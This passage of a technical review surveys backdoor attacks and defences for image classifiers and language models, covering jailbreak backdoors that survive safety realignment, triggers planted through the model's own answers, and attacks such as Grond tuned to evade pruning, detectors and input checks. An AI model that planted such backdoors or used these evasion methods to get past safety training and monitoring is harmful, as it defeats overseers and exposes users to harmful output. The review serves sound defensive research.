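The retraining attack requires someone to train the repaired model on poisoned data. This could happen if the user collects more data from the same contaminated source, but an attacker usually cannot force it. Min and colleagues therefore built a second attack that adds a faint extra pattern to each triggered input without changing the repaired model. This raised the ASR by an average of 66 percentage points. The attacker needs a copy of the repaired model to retrain and imitate in order to create the pattern. Patterns built against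 one repair also worked against others, though less well, with an average ASR of 32%.

Their own repair, Path-Aware Minimization, computes each update at a point partway back to the backdoored weights, which pushes the final network further from them. After retraining, the average ASR was below 8% on all three datasets, and clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 was about two percentage points lower than before the repair. But the method uses triggers recovered by BTI-DBF, one of the feature-space searches described earlier, so an attack that defeats the search may also weaken the repair.

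### Backdoors that wait for the user

All these repairs also assume that people will use the model as the defender leaves it. But many users download a general model and adapt it to their own task. In *BadBone*, Yang, Wen and colleagues (2026) built a backdoor that becomes active only after this adaptation.

The attack targets visual prompt learning, in which the user adapts a network to a new task without changing its weights. The user instead learns a border of pixels, called a prompt, to place around every image. The attacker cannot see the user's prompt, but can learn a similar one from similar data. The attack alternates between learning a prompt and training the network to misclassify images that have both the prompt and the trigger.

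Without a prompt, the trigger sent 0.10% of images to the target class, the same rate as in a clean network and about what chance would give among 1,000 classes. Once a user had trained a prompt for CIFAR-10, the ASR on a ResNet-50 network was 98.7%, compared with 12.4% for a clean network with its own prompt. Even a defender who had the trigger would see nothing wrong when testing it on the downloaded network without a prompt.

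Delaying the scan until the model is ready for use does not solve the problem. Yang and colleagues ran *Neural Cleanse* on six networks with the prompt in place, and all scored between 1.03 and 1.45, well under the threshold of 2. The prompt had already activated the backdoor, so this result cannot be explained by dormancy, which is the reason they give for the failure of such defences. Another detector, MNTD, which learns to recognise backdoored models from examples, identified both networks of one type but missed most of the others.

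Repairing the network before learning the prompt gave mixed results. A method that fine-tunes the network using a cleaned-up copy as a guide left the ASR on ResNet-50 at 99.1%. CLP removed the backdoor from a ResNet-18 network, but accuracy on the user's task fell from 77.5% to 52.1%. Yang and colleagues count this as a failure, which seems too harsh because a clean ResNet-18 with a prompt scored only 54.1% on the same task in their other tests. The attacker had trained the backdoored network on similar images, which raised its accuracy, and CLP mostly removed that gain.

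The attack lowered ResNet-50's accuracy on the original task from 76.2% to 72.0%, which a careful user might notice. It also requires the attacker to know roughly what the user's task will be, and the user to match the network's original classes to the new ones as the provider recommends. When Yang and colleagues prepared the backdoor with photographs of faces and the user's task was CIFAR-10, the ASR was still 79.3%, but accuracy was only 11.5%, too low for anyone to use the model.

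### Language models that refuse first

Developers train language models to refuse harmful requests, a process known as safety alignment. A jailbreak backdoor makes the model comply with harmful requests that contain a trigger. The obvious repair is realignment, which repeats some of the safety training.

*Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger and colleagues, January 2024) showed that conditional bad behaviour in a language model could persist through later safety training. Newer repairs have done better against at least one reproduction of that backdoor. *Persistent Jailbreak Backdoor Attack* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested repairs on this reproduction, a publicly released 7-billion-parameter model. Realignment reduced the attack success rate only from 93.2% to 92.0%. Pruning the least important weights reduced it to 0%, as did BEEAR, a method that finds shifts in the model's internal representations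 that produce unwanted behaviour and trains the model to behave safely despite them. BEEAR's developers built the reproduction, so this is not an independent test of their method.

Zhang and colleagues also designed a new backdoor. In most jailbreak backdoors, the trigger changes the answer from its first word, so safety training that teaches the model to begin with a refusal acts on the point where the backdoor takes effect. In the new attack, the model begins with a refusal whether or not the trigger is present, and departs from it only afterwards. This delay alone did not protect the backdoor from realignment. Without an extra training term that ties the departure to the trigger, the ASR fell from 96.2% to 0% after realignment.

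On Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, the full attack had an ASR of 98.6%. Standard realignment reduced this only to 98.1%, although it eliminated an ordinary backdoor that had started at 95.2%. Stronger versions of the usual repairs worked but damaged the model. The table gives the ASR and the score on MMLU-Pro, the multiple-choice exam mentioned earlier.

| Repair | ASR | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|
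| None | 98.6% | 47.2% |
| Realignment, 3 passes (standard) | 98.1% | 42.3% |
| Realignment, 5 passes | 85.6% | 41.8% |
| Realignment, 7 passes | 4.3% | 38.1% |
| Pruning 40% of weights | 60.6% | 33.7% |
| Pruning 50% of weights | 0.9% | 21.8% |

Das, Chantasantitam and colleagues (2026), in *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models*, found a similar trade-off for backdoors that slant a model's answers about a chosen subject. Retraining the model and checking its output against a second, trusted model both worked, but each either made the model substantially less capable or required a large amount of computation.

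### Who moves last

Zhang and colleagues then gave the defender the exact wording of the refusal that comes before the harmful text. The defender trained the model to keep refusing after those words, using the same settings as standard realignment. The ASR fell from 98.6% to 4.3% (9 of 208 test requests). A defender who also knew the trigger reduced it to 0%.

For the defender who knew only the refusal, this result came with a drop in the MMLU-Pro score from 47.5% to 42.9%, and in the score on a strict instruction-following test from 74.9% to 60.6%. Realignment itself probably caused most of the MMLU-Pro drop, because the standard version, which achieved almost nothing, left that score at 42.3%. Zhang and colleagues do not report how standard realignment affects instruction-following, so the cause of that drop is less clear.

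A supply-chain attacker has to release the model before the defender can repair it, but acting last helped the defender only when the defender knew what the attacker had done. Standard realignment also came after the attack, and it failed because the attacker had planned for it. Attackers can learn how a published repair works before they attack, whereas defenders normally learn how an attack works only after someone has discovered it.

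The attacker can also make such knowledge outdated. Zhang and colleagues tested a detector that looks for triggers by comparing the first few tokens of the model's answers. It caught none of the triggered inputs when it read up to 20 tokens, because the refusal took up the first 13, but it caught 98% when it read 30. They then trained a version with a refusal of about 30 tokens, and the detector caught none even when it read 50. The longer refusal took no more time to train and lowered the ASR only to 96.2%, while reading 50 tokens instead of the usual 10 makes the detector generate up to five times as much text. They did not test whether a model trained to continue one refusal would also resist a backdoor that used another. If not, the attacker could evade the informed repair by changing the refusal.

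## Checking inputs while the model is in use

A user who cannot find or remove a backdoor can still try to reject the inputs that activate it. Inference-stage defences do this by testing how the model reacts to each input, and they differ mainly in which reaction they measure.

### STRIP

In *STRIP*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2019) proposed a three-step test that needs only the model's output probabilities and a supply of clean images.

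1. Blend the incoming image with each of N randomly chosen clean images.
2. Run the model on every blend and compute the entropy of its prediction, a measure of how uncertain the model is.
3. Average the N entropies and flag the incoming image if the average falls below a threshold.

If the model gives class i a probability of yᵢ for the nth blend, the entropy of that prediction in bits is

Hₙ = −Σ yᵢ · log₂ yᵢ

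and the image's score is

H = (H₁ + H₂ + … + H_N) / N

Suppose a model has four classes. Given a clean photograph of a dog blended with one of a ship, the model might assign the classes probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, for an entropy of about 1.85 bits. If the dog photograph contains a trigger, the model might still assign 0.97 to the target class and 0.01 to each of the others, for an entropy of about 0.24 bits. STRIP flags the dog photograph if blending it with other images gives similarly low entropy.

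The method assumes that the trigger determines the model's output regardless of the image it is pasted on. This is true of simple backdoors, whose triggers attackers value because one sticker works on any object.

The defender sets the threshold from clean images alone. In one CIFAR-10 test, the entropy of clean images averaged 1.11 bits with a standard deviation of 0.31, and a threshold of 0.38 gave a false positive rate of 1%. At that rate, STRIP missed no triggered images on CIFAR-10 or GTSRB, but it missed 1.85% of the MNIST images with a small square as the trigger. Unlike *Neural Cleanse*, it worked against a faint picture that covered the whole image and against ten triggers for ten target classes. With ten blends per image, the check took about 6.1 milliseconds, compared with 4.6 for an ordinary prediction.

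Gao and colleagues concede that STRIP may miss triggers tied to certain source classes, such as TaCT's, because blending obscures the image content these triggers depend on.

### Imitating the entropy of clean images

Gao and colleagues also tested an attacker who knows about STRIP. The attacker planted 600 ordinary poisoned images, blended each with ten clean images, and added the resulting 6,000 blends to the training data with random labels. This trained the model to make uncertain predictions on blends containing the trigger. The entropies of clean and triggered images overlapped, and the ASR was still 99.95%. A data-only attacker could do this, although thousands of randomly labelled blends would be easy to notice in the training data.

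Gao and colleagues replied that the attack can be detected another way. The random labels also raised the entropy of the model's predictions on blends of clean images, which was now always above 3 bits (the maximum for ten classes is 3.32). A defender who measured this entropy would see that something was wrong with the model.

*Live Trojan Attacks on Deep Neural Networks* (2020) describes an attack that removes this trace too. The attacker retrains the model with two extra penalties, which make the entropies of clean and triggered images match each other and also match those from before the retraining. The penalties lowered clean accuracy from 99.12% to 97.36% and the ASR from 99.97% to 95.16%. The attack evaded both of Gao and colleagues' checks, but it required control over training.

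### A different trigger for every image

An attacker can also break STRIP's assumption directly, by making a trigger that works on only one image. Nguyen and Tran (2020), in *Input-Aware Dynamic Backdoor Attack*, trained a second network, called a generator, to produce a separate pattern for each input. Their attacker controls training and gives the classifier three kinds of image:

- about 80% are clean
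- about 10% carry their own trigger and the target label
- about 10% carry a trigger made for some other image, with the correct label

The last group teaches the classifier to ignore a trigger that does not match its image. The training also penalises

‖x − x′‖ / ‖g(x) − g(x′)‖

where g(x) is the pattern for image x. This ratio is large when two different images receive similar patterns, so it pushes the generator to vary them.

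| Dataset | Clean accuracy | ASR | Accuracy with another image's trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.54% | 99.54% | 95.25% |
| CIFAR-10 | 94.65% | 99.32% | 88.16% |
| GTSRB | 99.27% | 99.84% | 96.80% |

The attack passed *Neural Cleanse* on all three datasets, but only with the mismatched triggers. Without them, any trigger worked on any image, and *Neural Cleanse* easily detected the backdoor, with an anomaly index of 9.43.

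Blending changes an image's content, so in principle the trigger should stop matching and the model's predictions should vary as they do for a clean image. Nguyen and Tran report that the entropies of triggered and clean images covered a similar range, but they show this only in a chart and give no detection rate.

*TED++* (Le, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) later found the opposite. Against the same attack, STRIP had an AUROC of 0.987 on CIFAR-10 and 0.998 on GTSRB. AUROC is the probability that a detector scores a random triggered input as more suspicious than a random clean one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

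One possible explanation is that a blend still contains a faint copy of the original image along with its matching trigger, whereas the classifier learned to ignore triggers on entirely different images. Another of Nguyen and Tran's results fits this explanation. Heavy smoothing reduced the CIFAR-10 model's clean accuracy to 35.24% but left the ASR at 99.67%, so the trigger still matched a badly degraded image. Neither paper tests this explanation, and the evidence that input-aware triggers defeat STRIP is weaker than the evidence that they defeat *Neural Cleanse*.

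The attack is also less convenient, because the attacker must compute a new pattern for every input and cannot reuse a single printed sticker. Nguyen and Tran acknowledge that the patterns look unnatural.

### SCALE-UP

Guo, Li and colleagues (2023), in *SCALE-UP*, kept the idea of disturbing the input but replaced blending with brightening. Their method multiplies every pixel value by 3, 5, 7, 9 and 11, with values capped at the maximum brightness, and measures how often the model's label stays the same:

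consistency = (number of multipliers n for which C(n·x) = C(x)) / 5

Here C(x) is the label the model gives to image x. A clean image that keeps its label only at the first multiplier scores 0.2, and a triggered image that keeps its label at all five multipliers scores 1. The method flags images with high scores. It needs only the predicted labels, so it suits a user who pays for access to a model and cannot see its probabilities.

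Guo and colleagues assume that brightening an image destroys its ordinary content sooner than the trigger's effect. They support this with a proof for a simplified model, but the proof only covers the case where poisoned samples become about as numerous as clean ones, which is far above a typical poison rate.

SCALE-UP did well against two attacks where STRIP failed. Against WaNet's warped images on CIFAR-10, STRIP had an AUROC of 0.475, while SCALE-UP had 0.918. Against ISSBA, which hides a different faint trigger in each image, STRIP had 0.498 and SCALE-UP had 0.945.

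Guo and colleagues then tested an attacker who knows SCALE-UP. This attacker also trains the model on brightened copies of the triggered images with their correct labels, so that brightening switches the backdoor off. SCALE-UP's AUROC fell to 0.467. However, adding a little random noise to each input sharply reduced this backdoor's ASR, while an ordinary backdoor survived the same noise.

The noise is a second defence, which Guo and colleagues chose after seeing the attack. An attacker who expected it could train on noisy triggered images as well, but Guo and colleagues did not test whether this would restore the backdoor. They tried the adaptive attack only with the BadNets patch on CIFAR-10.

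### Following an input through the layers

STRIP and SCALE-UP look only at the model's output. TED, or Topological Evolution Dynamics, which researchers published in 2024, uses the latent representations at every layer. The defender keeps a set of clean reference images. At each layer, TED sorts them by their distance from the incoming image and records the rank of the closest one that belongs to the predicted class. The result is a list with one rank per layer:

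TED(x) = [K₁(x), K₂(x), …, K_N(x)]

Suppose a network has five layers. A clean deer image might have ranks of 3, 2, 1, 1 and 1, because other deer are close to it throughout. A truck image with a trigger that makes the model answer "deer" might have ranks of 40, 35, 20, 4 and 1, because it starts among the trucks and ends among the deer. The changes from layer to layer add up to 2 for the deer and 39 for the truck. TED learns what lists of ranks from clean images look like and flags unusual ones.

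The defence assumes that a triggered input has to travel further than a clean one to reach the target class. This is harder for an attacker to avoid than a dominant trigger, because the first layers still process a truck with a small patch much like any other truck. But clean images also vary, so if the target class is deer, the attacker only has to keep the truck's ranks within the range found for clean deer images.

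*TED-LaST*, a successor from some of the same researchers, appeared in June 2025 and is designed to resist three data-poisoning tricks. "Laundry" adds triggered images with correct labels, "slow release" uses partial triggers in training, and "target mapping" makes one trigger lead to different target classes, depending on the source class or the trigger's strength. Adaptive-Blend and Adaptive-Patch already combine the first two.

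TED compares every input with clean images from all classes, so an input classified as "deer" may pass even if its path through the layers is unusual for deer, because that path would be normal for some other class. *TED-LaST* trains a separate detector for each predicted class. It also gives more weight to layers where that class forms a distinct cluster, and zero weight to the layer where the cluster is least distinct.

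The table gives the share of triggered inputs that each defence caught, calculated from the precision and F1 scores that *TED-LaST* reports. The false positive rates were between 4% and 8%.

| Defence | Adaptive-Blend, CIFAR-10 | Adaptive-Patch, CIFAR-10 | Adaptive-Blend, GTSRB | Adaptive-Patch, GTSRB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STRIP | 4% | 1% | 7% | 4% |
| TED | 57% | 70% | 96% | 45% |
| TED-LaST | 93% | 91% | 97% | 100% |

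STRIP did no better than flagging inputs at random. TED-LaST used 200 clean images per class, which would be hard to get for someone who has only downloaded a model.

The researchers also built stronger attacks by adding target mapping to the other tricks. TED-LaST's worst result on CIFAR-10 was against slow release combined with targets that depend on both source class and trigger strength. It caught about 80% of triggered inputs, compared with 44% for TED. About one in five would still pass, which might be enough for an attacker who can submit many inputs. With all three tricks combined, TED-LaST caught about 85%. The ASR of that attack was 84.1%, and the model's clean accuracy was 78.8%, compared with 86.4% under a plain patch attack.

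None of these attackers knew about TED-LaST, so none tuned an attack to lower the score it computes. Adaptive-Blend and Adaptive-Patch are older than the defence, and the new combinations use known tricks. A supply-chain attacker could try to lower that score by penalising any distance between triggered images and the target class at every layer, much as Tan and Shokri did for a single representation.

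### TED++ and the shortage of clean images

TED is also weak when it has only a few clean reference images. The one closest to a triggered input may belong to the target class even if it is very far away. The input then gets the best possible rank, although it resembles nothing in that class.

TED++, which Le and colleagues published in October 2025, therefore adds a limit on distance. At each layer, it uses the spacing between clean images of the same class to estimate how far a normal input should be from its neighbours. An input beyond that limit receives the worst possible rank. With ten classes and five reference images in each, a truck image containing the trigger but far from every deer image would have a rank of 50 instead of 1.

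With five clean images per class on CIFAR-10, TED averaged an AUROC of 0.830 across nine attacks, and TED++ averaged 0.967. Against Adaptive-Blend the figures were 0.623 and 0.931, and against TaCT they were 0.686 and 1.000. TED did better against plain Blend and WaNet. With only two images per class, TED's average fell to 0.692 and TED++'s fell to 0.946.

Le and colleagues argue that any poisoned input inherently takes a different path through the network, and that their results cast doubt on Qi and colleagues' conclusion that separation can fail. The experiments do not support such a general claim, because all nine attacks predate TED++ and none was designed to keep triggered inputs within its distance limits. Adaptive-Blend targets defences that examine one representation, so its failure against a detector that uses many layers is weak evidence that an attack designed for many layers would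 also fail. Le and colleagues also did not compare TED++ with TED-LaST.

Another attack from the same month, *Rounding-Guided Backdoor Injection in Deep Learning Model Quantization* (2025), plants the backdoor without ordinary training, by choosing whether to round each weight up or down when a model is compressed. TED performed poorly against it in most settings. The attack changes the weights only slightly, and the paper reports that its features differ from those of backdoors planted in the usual ways.

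### The same defence in different hands

The results of comparing these defences depend heavily on who ran the comparison. Guo et al. and Le et al. both tested STRIP and SCALE-UP on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-family networks, and measured the following AUROCs.

| Defence and attack | Guo and colleagues | Le and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| STRIP against BadNets | 0.989 | 0.641 |
| STRIP against WaNet | 0.475 | 0.456 |
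| SCALE-UP against BadNets | 0.971 | 0.964 |
| SCALE-UP against WaNet | 0.918 | 0.725 |

BadNets is the kind of attack STRIP was made for, yet Le and colleagues found that STRIP barely detected it. They also reported an AUROC of 0.910 for STRIP against Adaptive-Blend, which almost always evaded STRIP in the *TED-LaST* experiments. The strength of the blending, the trigger and the training settings may all affect the result. SCALE-UP's AUROC against WaNet fell to 0.301 on GTSRB, which means triggered images kept their labels less often than clean ones. Le and colleagues point out that the cap on brightness can distort the trigger. Users of these defences would need to test them on their own models, but without a triggered input they can measure only false positives.

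### Triggers in the model's own answers

Filters for language models usually inspect what the user writes. *The Model Plants the Trigger* (Zhang, Guan and colleagues, October 2026), by a different team from the one behind the delayed-refusal backdoor, puts the trigger in what the model writes. The user first asks a harmless question that tends to draw out a particular uncommon word. Once the model's answer has put that word in the conversation, the model complies with a harmful request that it would otherwise refuse, even though neither of the user's messages contains the word.

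Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned four open models on 1,000 conversations each, with poison rates of 5%, 10% and 20%. The attack success rate (ASR), which counts only conversations in which the word appeared, was between 83.8% and 100%. In the main test, the word appeared in only 22% to 65% of conversations. For Gemma-7B at a 5% poison rate, the ASR was 100%, but the word appeared in only 22% of conversations, so the whole attack worked about 22% of the time.

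An attacker can choose questions that elicit the word more reliably. With five hand-picked questions, every model used the word in all 200 trials. Zhang and colleagues therefore treat the reported ASR as the success rate of the whole attack. That is plausible, but in those trials they measured only whether the word appeared, not whether the harmful request then succeeded.

The backdoor hardly affected other behaviour. After an ordinary first question, the models refused at least 96% of harmful requests. However, Gemma-7B at a 5% poison rate refused only 82.7% of requests when the attacker's question had failed to produce the word. The model may have learned to respond partly to the kind of question, in which case the user's messages would contain some evidence of the attack.

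Zhang and colleagues tested three defences that work on the input. ONION deletes words that make a sentence less fluent, back-translation rewrites the text by translating it into German and back, and RAP adds a rare word and checks how much the prediction changes. They also tested storing the model's weights with four bits each. The table gives the ASR at a 5% poison rate.

| Model | No defence | ONION | Back-translation | RAP | Four-bit weights |
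|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 93.8% | 84.2% | 75.8% | 92.2% | 88.3% |
| Mistral-7B | 100% | 100% | 97.4% | 83.3% | 100% |
| Gemma-7B | 100% | 100% | 96.2% | 100% | 100% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 83.8% | 90.3% | 71.0% | 81.6% | 75.0% |

The ASR leaves out conversations without the word, so some of these figures are based on fewer than 70 conversations, and small differences between them mean little. Back-translation had the most consistent effect, but it never brought the ASR below 70%.

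The attacker in this study knew that input filters assume the trigger comes from the user, while the defender did not know that it might come from the model. Zhang and colleagues did not test three possible defences. A filter could cover the whole conversation, including the model's answers, although ONION might still miss a trigger word that fits naturally into its sentence. Rewording the model's earlier answers before it reads them again could remove the trigger without identifying it. A check on the final answer could catch the harmful text.

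The trigger word did leave a trace inside the model. Earlier research had identified a direction in language models' activations that is associated with refusing. In a test of 100 pairs of conversations, the two conversations in each pair were identical except that the model's first answer contained the trigger word in one and another word in the other. Activation along this direction was lower with the trigger in 95 pairs, and the average fell from 71.0 to 67.9. A defender who does not know the trigger word cannot make this comparison, and would have to recognise a drop this small among the normal differences between conversations.

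## Defences and attacks that span several stages

An attacker who tunes a backdoor to evade one kind of check may leave it vulnerable to another. If that usually happens, a defender could run several imperfect checks at different stages and rely on each to catch what the others miss. Xu and colleagues' tests of 12 published attacks and 17 defences give some evidence on whether it does. The defences were nine repairs, five detectors that inspect a trained model, two that check inputs, and one filter for training data. The team tested the repairs against all 12 attacks, but tested each detector and the filter against at most three older attacks and a new one it had built.

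### Hiding from one check and failing another

Xu and colleagues planted each backdoor in a ResNet-18 network trained on CIFAR-10, normally at a poison rate of 5%, and applied the repairs one at a time. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) for six of the attacks and five of the repairs. The RNP repair makes the network unlearn and then relearn the clean task, which exposes the neurons that only the backdoor relies on. The FST repair fine-tunes the network while pushing its features away from the original ones. Narcissus is a clean-label attack whose trigger imitates features of the target class.

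| Attack | No repair | Fine-pruning | CLP | RNP | FT-SAM | FST |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 100% | 71.7% | 49.0% | 13.8% | 2.8% | 13.1% |
| Blend | 100% | 100% | 0.5% | 58.0% | 1.7% | 100% |
| WaNet | 99.4% | 4.6% | 2.1% | 3.2% | 1.0% | 0% |
| Input-aware | 97.1% | 1.2% | 0.7% | 0.4% | 2.9% | 0% |
| Adaptive-Blend | 99.7% | 95.5% | 99.6% | 1.6% | 22.4% | 1.2% |
| Narcissus | 99.6% | 96.5% | 97.8% | 94.6% | 24.0% | 54.2% |

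WaNet, which uses warped images, evades Neural Cleanse, but fine-pruning, one of the oldest repair methods, cut its attack success rate from 99.37% to 4.60%. The input-aware attack also evades Neural Cleanse and did no better against fine-pruning. Adaptive-Blend evades data filters, but Reconstructive Neuron Pruning (RNP) cut its success rate from 99.67% to 1.56%.

To explain these results, Xu and colleagues measured how strongly each neuron reacts to the trigger:

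reaction of neuron k = average of ‖fₖ(x) − fₖ(T(x))‖ over clean images x

Here fₖ is the neuron's output and T adds the trigger. In the backdoored networks, a few neurons reacted to the trigger far more than the rest. For each of ten attacks, switching off the most reactive neurons destroyed the backdoor while clean accuracy stayed high. These neurons were present even when the attack made the trigger invisible or mixed poisoned and clean latent representations. Without the trigger, a defender cannot measure the reaction directly, but Xu and colleagues argue that pruning and fine-tuning work because they find and change the same neurons by other means.

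The Adaptive-Blend result may not show a backdoor passing one stage and failing at another, because a data filter might also have caught the version that RNP repaired. That version used a poison rate of 5%, or 2,500 images, whereas the attack's designers altered 300 and found that the attack became much easier to detect with close to 1,000 payload samples. RNP also lowered clean accuracy from 92.7% to 78.6%, which few users would accept. FST did better, with an ASR of 1.2% and a clean accuracy of 90.9%.

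In *Pick your Poison*, Lukas and Kerschbaum (2023) tested an Adaptive-Blend backdoor at a low poison rate. With only 50 poisoned images, it had an ASR of 94%. Their own repair, which used 500 clean images and was allowed to lower accuracy by at most two percentage points, reduced the ASR to 0%. However, Qi and colleagues had measured an ASR of only 18.1% with 50 payload samples, so the two versions of the attack must differ in some important way.

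The table also shows that adding a check from another stage does not help if it is the wrong check. Fine-pruning and CLP barely weakened Adaptive-Blend, so a defender who combined SPECTRE with either might still not have stopped it. On CIFAR-10, FT-SAM alone cut the success rates of all 12 attacks to 24% or less, which supports using one good repair as much as using several checks. FT-SAM was less reliable on a set of photographs in 200 classes, where it left Narcissus at 83.4% and AdvDoor, which uses a faint adversarial pattern as its trigger, at 98.9%.

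### Grond, a backdoor with no prominent neurons

Most of these attackers had not prepared for repairs. Xu and colleagues therefore designed an attack called Grond to evade checks on the input, the latent representations and the weights.

1. The attacker trains a separate clean network and uses it to compute one faint pattern that pushes images of any kind towards the target class. On CIFAR-10 the pattern changes no pixel value by more than 8 on a scale of 0 to 255.
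2. The attacker adds the pattern to some training images that already belong to the target class, so every label stays correct.
3. The attacker trains the network on this data. After each pass, the attacker computes the sensitivity of every channel with the measure that CLP uses for pruning.
4. If a channel's sensitivity is more than three standard deviations above the average for its layer, the attacker replaces its weights with the layer's average weights. Training then continues.

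The last step matters most. CLP prunes channels with unusually high sensitivity, so the attacker runs a similar test during training and reduces the sensitivity of any channel CLP would prune. The network can then keep the backdoor only by spreading it over many channels. Setting these channels' weights to zero instead, as ordinary pruning does, stopped the training from converging.

The table gives the ASR on CIFAR-10 at two poison rates.

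| Repair | Grond, 5% poisoned | Grond, 0.5% poisoned |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98.0% | 92.9% |
| Fine-pruning | 99.7% | 91.0% |
| ANP | 94.0% | 84.0% |
| CLP | 87.9% | 86.8% |
| RNP | 85.2% | 84.6% |
| Plain fine-tuning | 94.3% | 83.0% |
| FT-SAM | 80.1% | 76.9% |
| I-BAU | 93.9% | 79.7% |
| FST | 99.9% | 92.7% |
| BTI-DBF, with retraining | 99.0% | 91.8% |

At the 5% poison rate, the ASR averaged 91.71% after the four pruning repairs and 93.44% after the five fine-tuning repairs. The attack reduced clean accuracy only slightly, to 93.4% at the higher poison rate and 94.4% at the lower one, compared with about 94.8% for a clean network.

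The attacker designed the flattening step to counter CLP's measure, but it also protected the backdoor from repairs that work differently. On InceptionNeXt, a more recent image network, FT-SAM reduced a version of the attack without flattening to 2.4%, while the full attack stayed at 92.0%. Flattening also helped BadNets and Blend survive ANP, but it did little for WaNet and the input-aware attack. Xu and colleagues suspect that those two attacks depend on a few strong internal features.

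Training against adversarial examples did not remove Grond's backdoor, even though its trigger is a kind of adversarial example. The training raised the network's accuracy under an adversarial attack from 3.8% to 62.2%, but the ASR fell only to 89.7%.

### Which checks Grond passed

For each poison rate, Xu and colleagues trained 20 Grond networks and ran five detectors on them. At 5%, *Neural Cleanse* and Tabor, which both search for triggers, each flagged five networks. BTI-DBF flagged three, and FeatureRE and Unicorn did not correctly identify any. At 0.5%, BTI-DBF again flagged three, *Neural Cleanse* flagged one, and the other detectors flagged none.

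The input checks did no better. SCALE-UP caught 24.4% of triggered images at the higher poison rate while wrongly flagging 17.7% of clean ones. At the lower rate it flagged clean images more often than triggered ones. IBD-PSC, which scales the network's weights instead of the image's brightness, caught every BadNets and Blend image but no Grond images.

One data-stage defence, Qi and colleagues' method of mixing randomly labelled clean images into training, did catch the 5% version. It found 2,499 of the 2,500 poisoned images and wrongly flagged 1.4% of the clean ones. At a poison rate of 2.5%, however, it found only 115 of 1,250 and flagged 14.8% of the clean images, which is worse than choosing at random. Grond's trigger consists of features that already suggest the target class, so the random labels weaken the trigger's effect along with the network's ability to classify ordinary images.

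A supply-chain attacker does not have to show anyone the training data, so this filter would help only a defender who could demand the data and train on it. An attacker who expected such a demand could use the 0.5% version, of which the filter found 36%. That version kept an ASR of at least 76.9% after every repair.

### What Grond does not establish

Grond needs a supply-chain attacker, because the flattening happens during training. Xu and colleagues tried to get the same effect from data alone. They replaced the flattening with triggered images, correctly labelled and added to all the classes, to keep the network from reacting too strongly to the trigger. The most successful version had an ASR of 90.8% before repair and 5.8% after CLP, which needs no clean images. Other data-only methods might work better.

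Grond's resistance to FT-SAM also depends on the network. On DenseNet-121, FT-SAM cut the ASR to 16.9%. On a small InceptionNeXt network, it cut the ASR to 2.2% when the attacker had computed the trigger on a ResNet-18, but only to 90.1% when the attacker had computed it on the same small network. An attacker who publishes a model can choose a favourable combination of model and trigger network, while one who trains a model to a customer's design has less choice.

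Xu and colleagues tested Grond against each defence separately. They never ran a filter, a detector, a repair and an input check in sequence on the same backdoor, or two repairs one after the other. Their detector results only put limits on what a combination of detectors would achieve. At the 5% poison rate, Neural Cleanse and Tabor each flagged five of the 20 networks, and BTI-DBF flagged three. Running all three would catch five networks if their detections overlapped as much as possible, and 13 if no two detectors flagged the same network. At the 0.5% rate, the total would be three or four.

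### A pipeline with four stages

Abroshan and colleagues (2026) built and tested a combined defence, called Multi-Stage Backdoor Detection (MSBD). It has four parts:

- Stage A estimates how much influence each training sample has on the model and screens out suspicious samples.
- Stage B searches the trained model for a trigger by optimisation, as *Neural Cleanse* does.
- Stage C analyses which neurons are active together and looks for suspicious subnetworks.
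- Stage D monitors the model in use. It compares inputs with trigger signatures and tests whether predictions stay the same when the input changes slightly.

Stages B and C both belong to the model stage in the usual three-way division, so MSBD covers all three stages.

Abroshan and colleagues tested MSBD on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and GTSRB and report an average F1 score of 99.0%. The F1 score combines precision, which is the share of flagged items that really are poisoned, with recall, which is the share of poisoned items that the defence flags:

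F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

These tests used a BadNets-style patch as the attack. MSBD scored higher than STRIP, and the comparison also included *Neural Cleanse*, Activation Clustering, Spectral Signatures and fine-pruning. But most of those defences were designed for patch attacks, and in earlier tests several of them caught almost every poisoned or triggered image on their own. A high score against BadNets therefore cannot show that several stages are better than one good one. Abroshan and colleagues justify their design by arguing that adaptive attackers can evade a single stage, but a BadNets attacker does not try to evade defences.

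An attacker might also defeat several of MSBD's stages with one change. TaCT, whose trigger works only on images from one source class, usually evades *Neural Cleanse*, so stage B could miss it. Stage D would then probably have no signature to look for. STRIP can fail against this kind of trigger, and stage D's consistency check may fail too. Stages A and C might still catch the attack.

A check with a high F1 score in testing can also raise many false alarms in real use. If half of the test inputs carry a trigger, precision and recall of 99% correspond to a false positive rate of about 1%. If only one input in 1,000 carries a trigger in real use, a million inputs would include 1,000 triggered ones. The same check would catch 990 of them and wrongly flag about 9,990 clean inputs. Its precision would fall to 9% and its F1 score to about 17%.

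### The arithmetic of combined checks

Suppose a defender runs three checks, and each misses 10% of attacks. If the misses are independent, all three checks miss an attack with probability

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001

or 0.1%. That is the argument for combining checks at its most favourable. Out of 1,000 attacks, each check misses 100, but only one gets past all three.

The three checks' misses may not be independent. If all three miss the same 100 attacks, the combination misses 10%, no better than one check alone. The combined miss rate on a given collection of attacks cannot exceed the lowest individual rate, so 10% is the upper limit here. That limit applies only to the collection the defender tested. An adaptive attacker who can work out which 100 attacks pass will use only those, and the defence will miss every one.

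False alarms add up even without an attacker. If each check wrongly flags 5% of clean items and the defender rejects anything that any check flags, the combined false positive rate, again assuming independence, is

1 − 0.95³ ≈ 0.143

or about 14%. It could be as low as 5% if the checks all flag the same clean items, or as high as 15% if they never do. To keep the combined rate at 5% with independent checks, the defender would have to limit each one to about 1.7%. Stricter thresholds for raising an alarm mean that each check misses more attacks.

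The defender could instead reject an item only when at least two of the three checks flag it. If the checks' errors are independent, this majority vote has a false positive rate of about 0.7% and misses 2.8% of attacks. But an attack now needs to evade only two checks. If each pair of checks fails together on a different 5% of attacks, each check still misses 10% but the vote misses 15%, so a majority vote can miss more attacks than any of its checks would alone.

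These figures assume that all the checks judge the same thing, as several input checks do, but checks at different stages judge different things. The relevant failure rate for a data filter is how often it leaves enough poisoned samples to create a working backdoor that the later checks also miss, not the share of poisoned samples it misses. A false alarm also makes the defender lose a training sample at the data stage, a whole model at the model stage, and a user's request at the inference stage.

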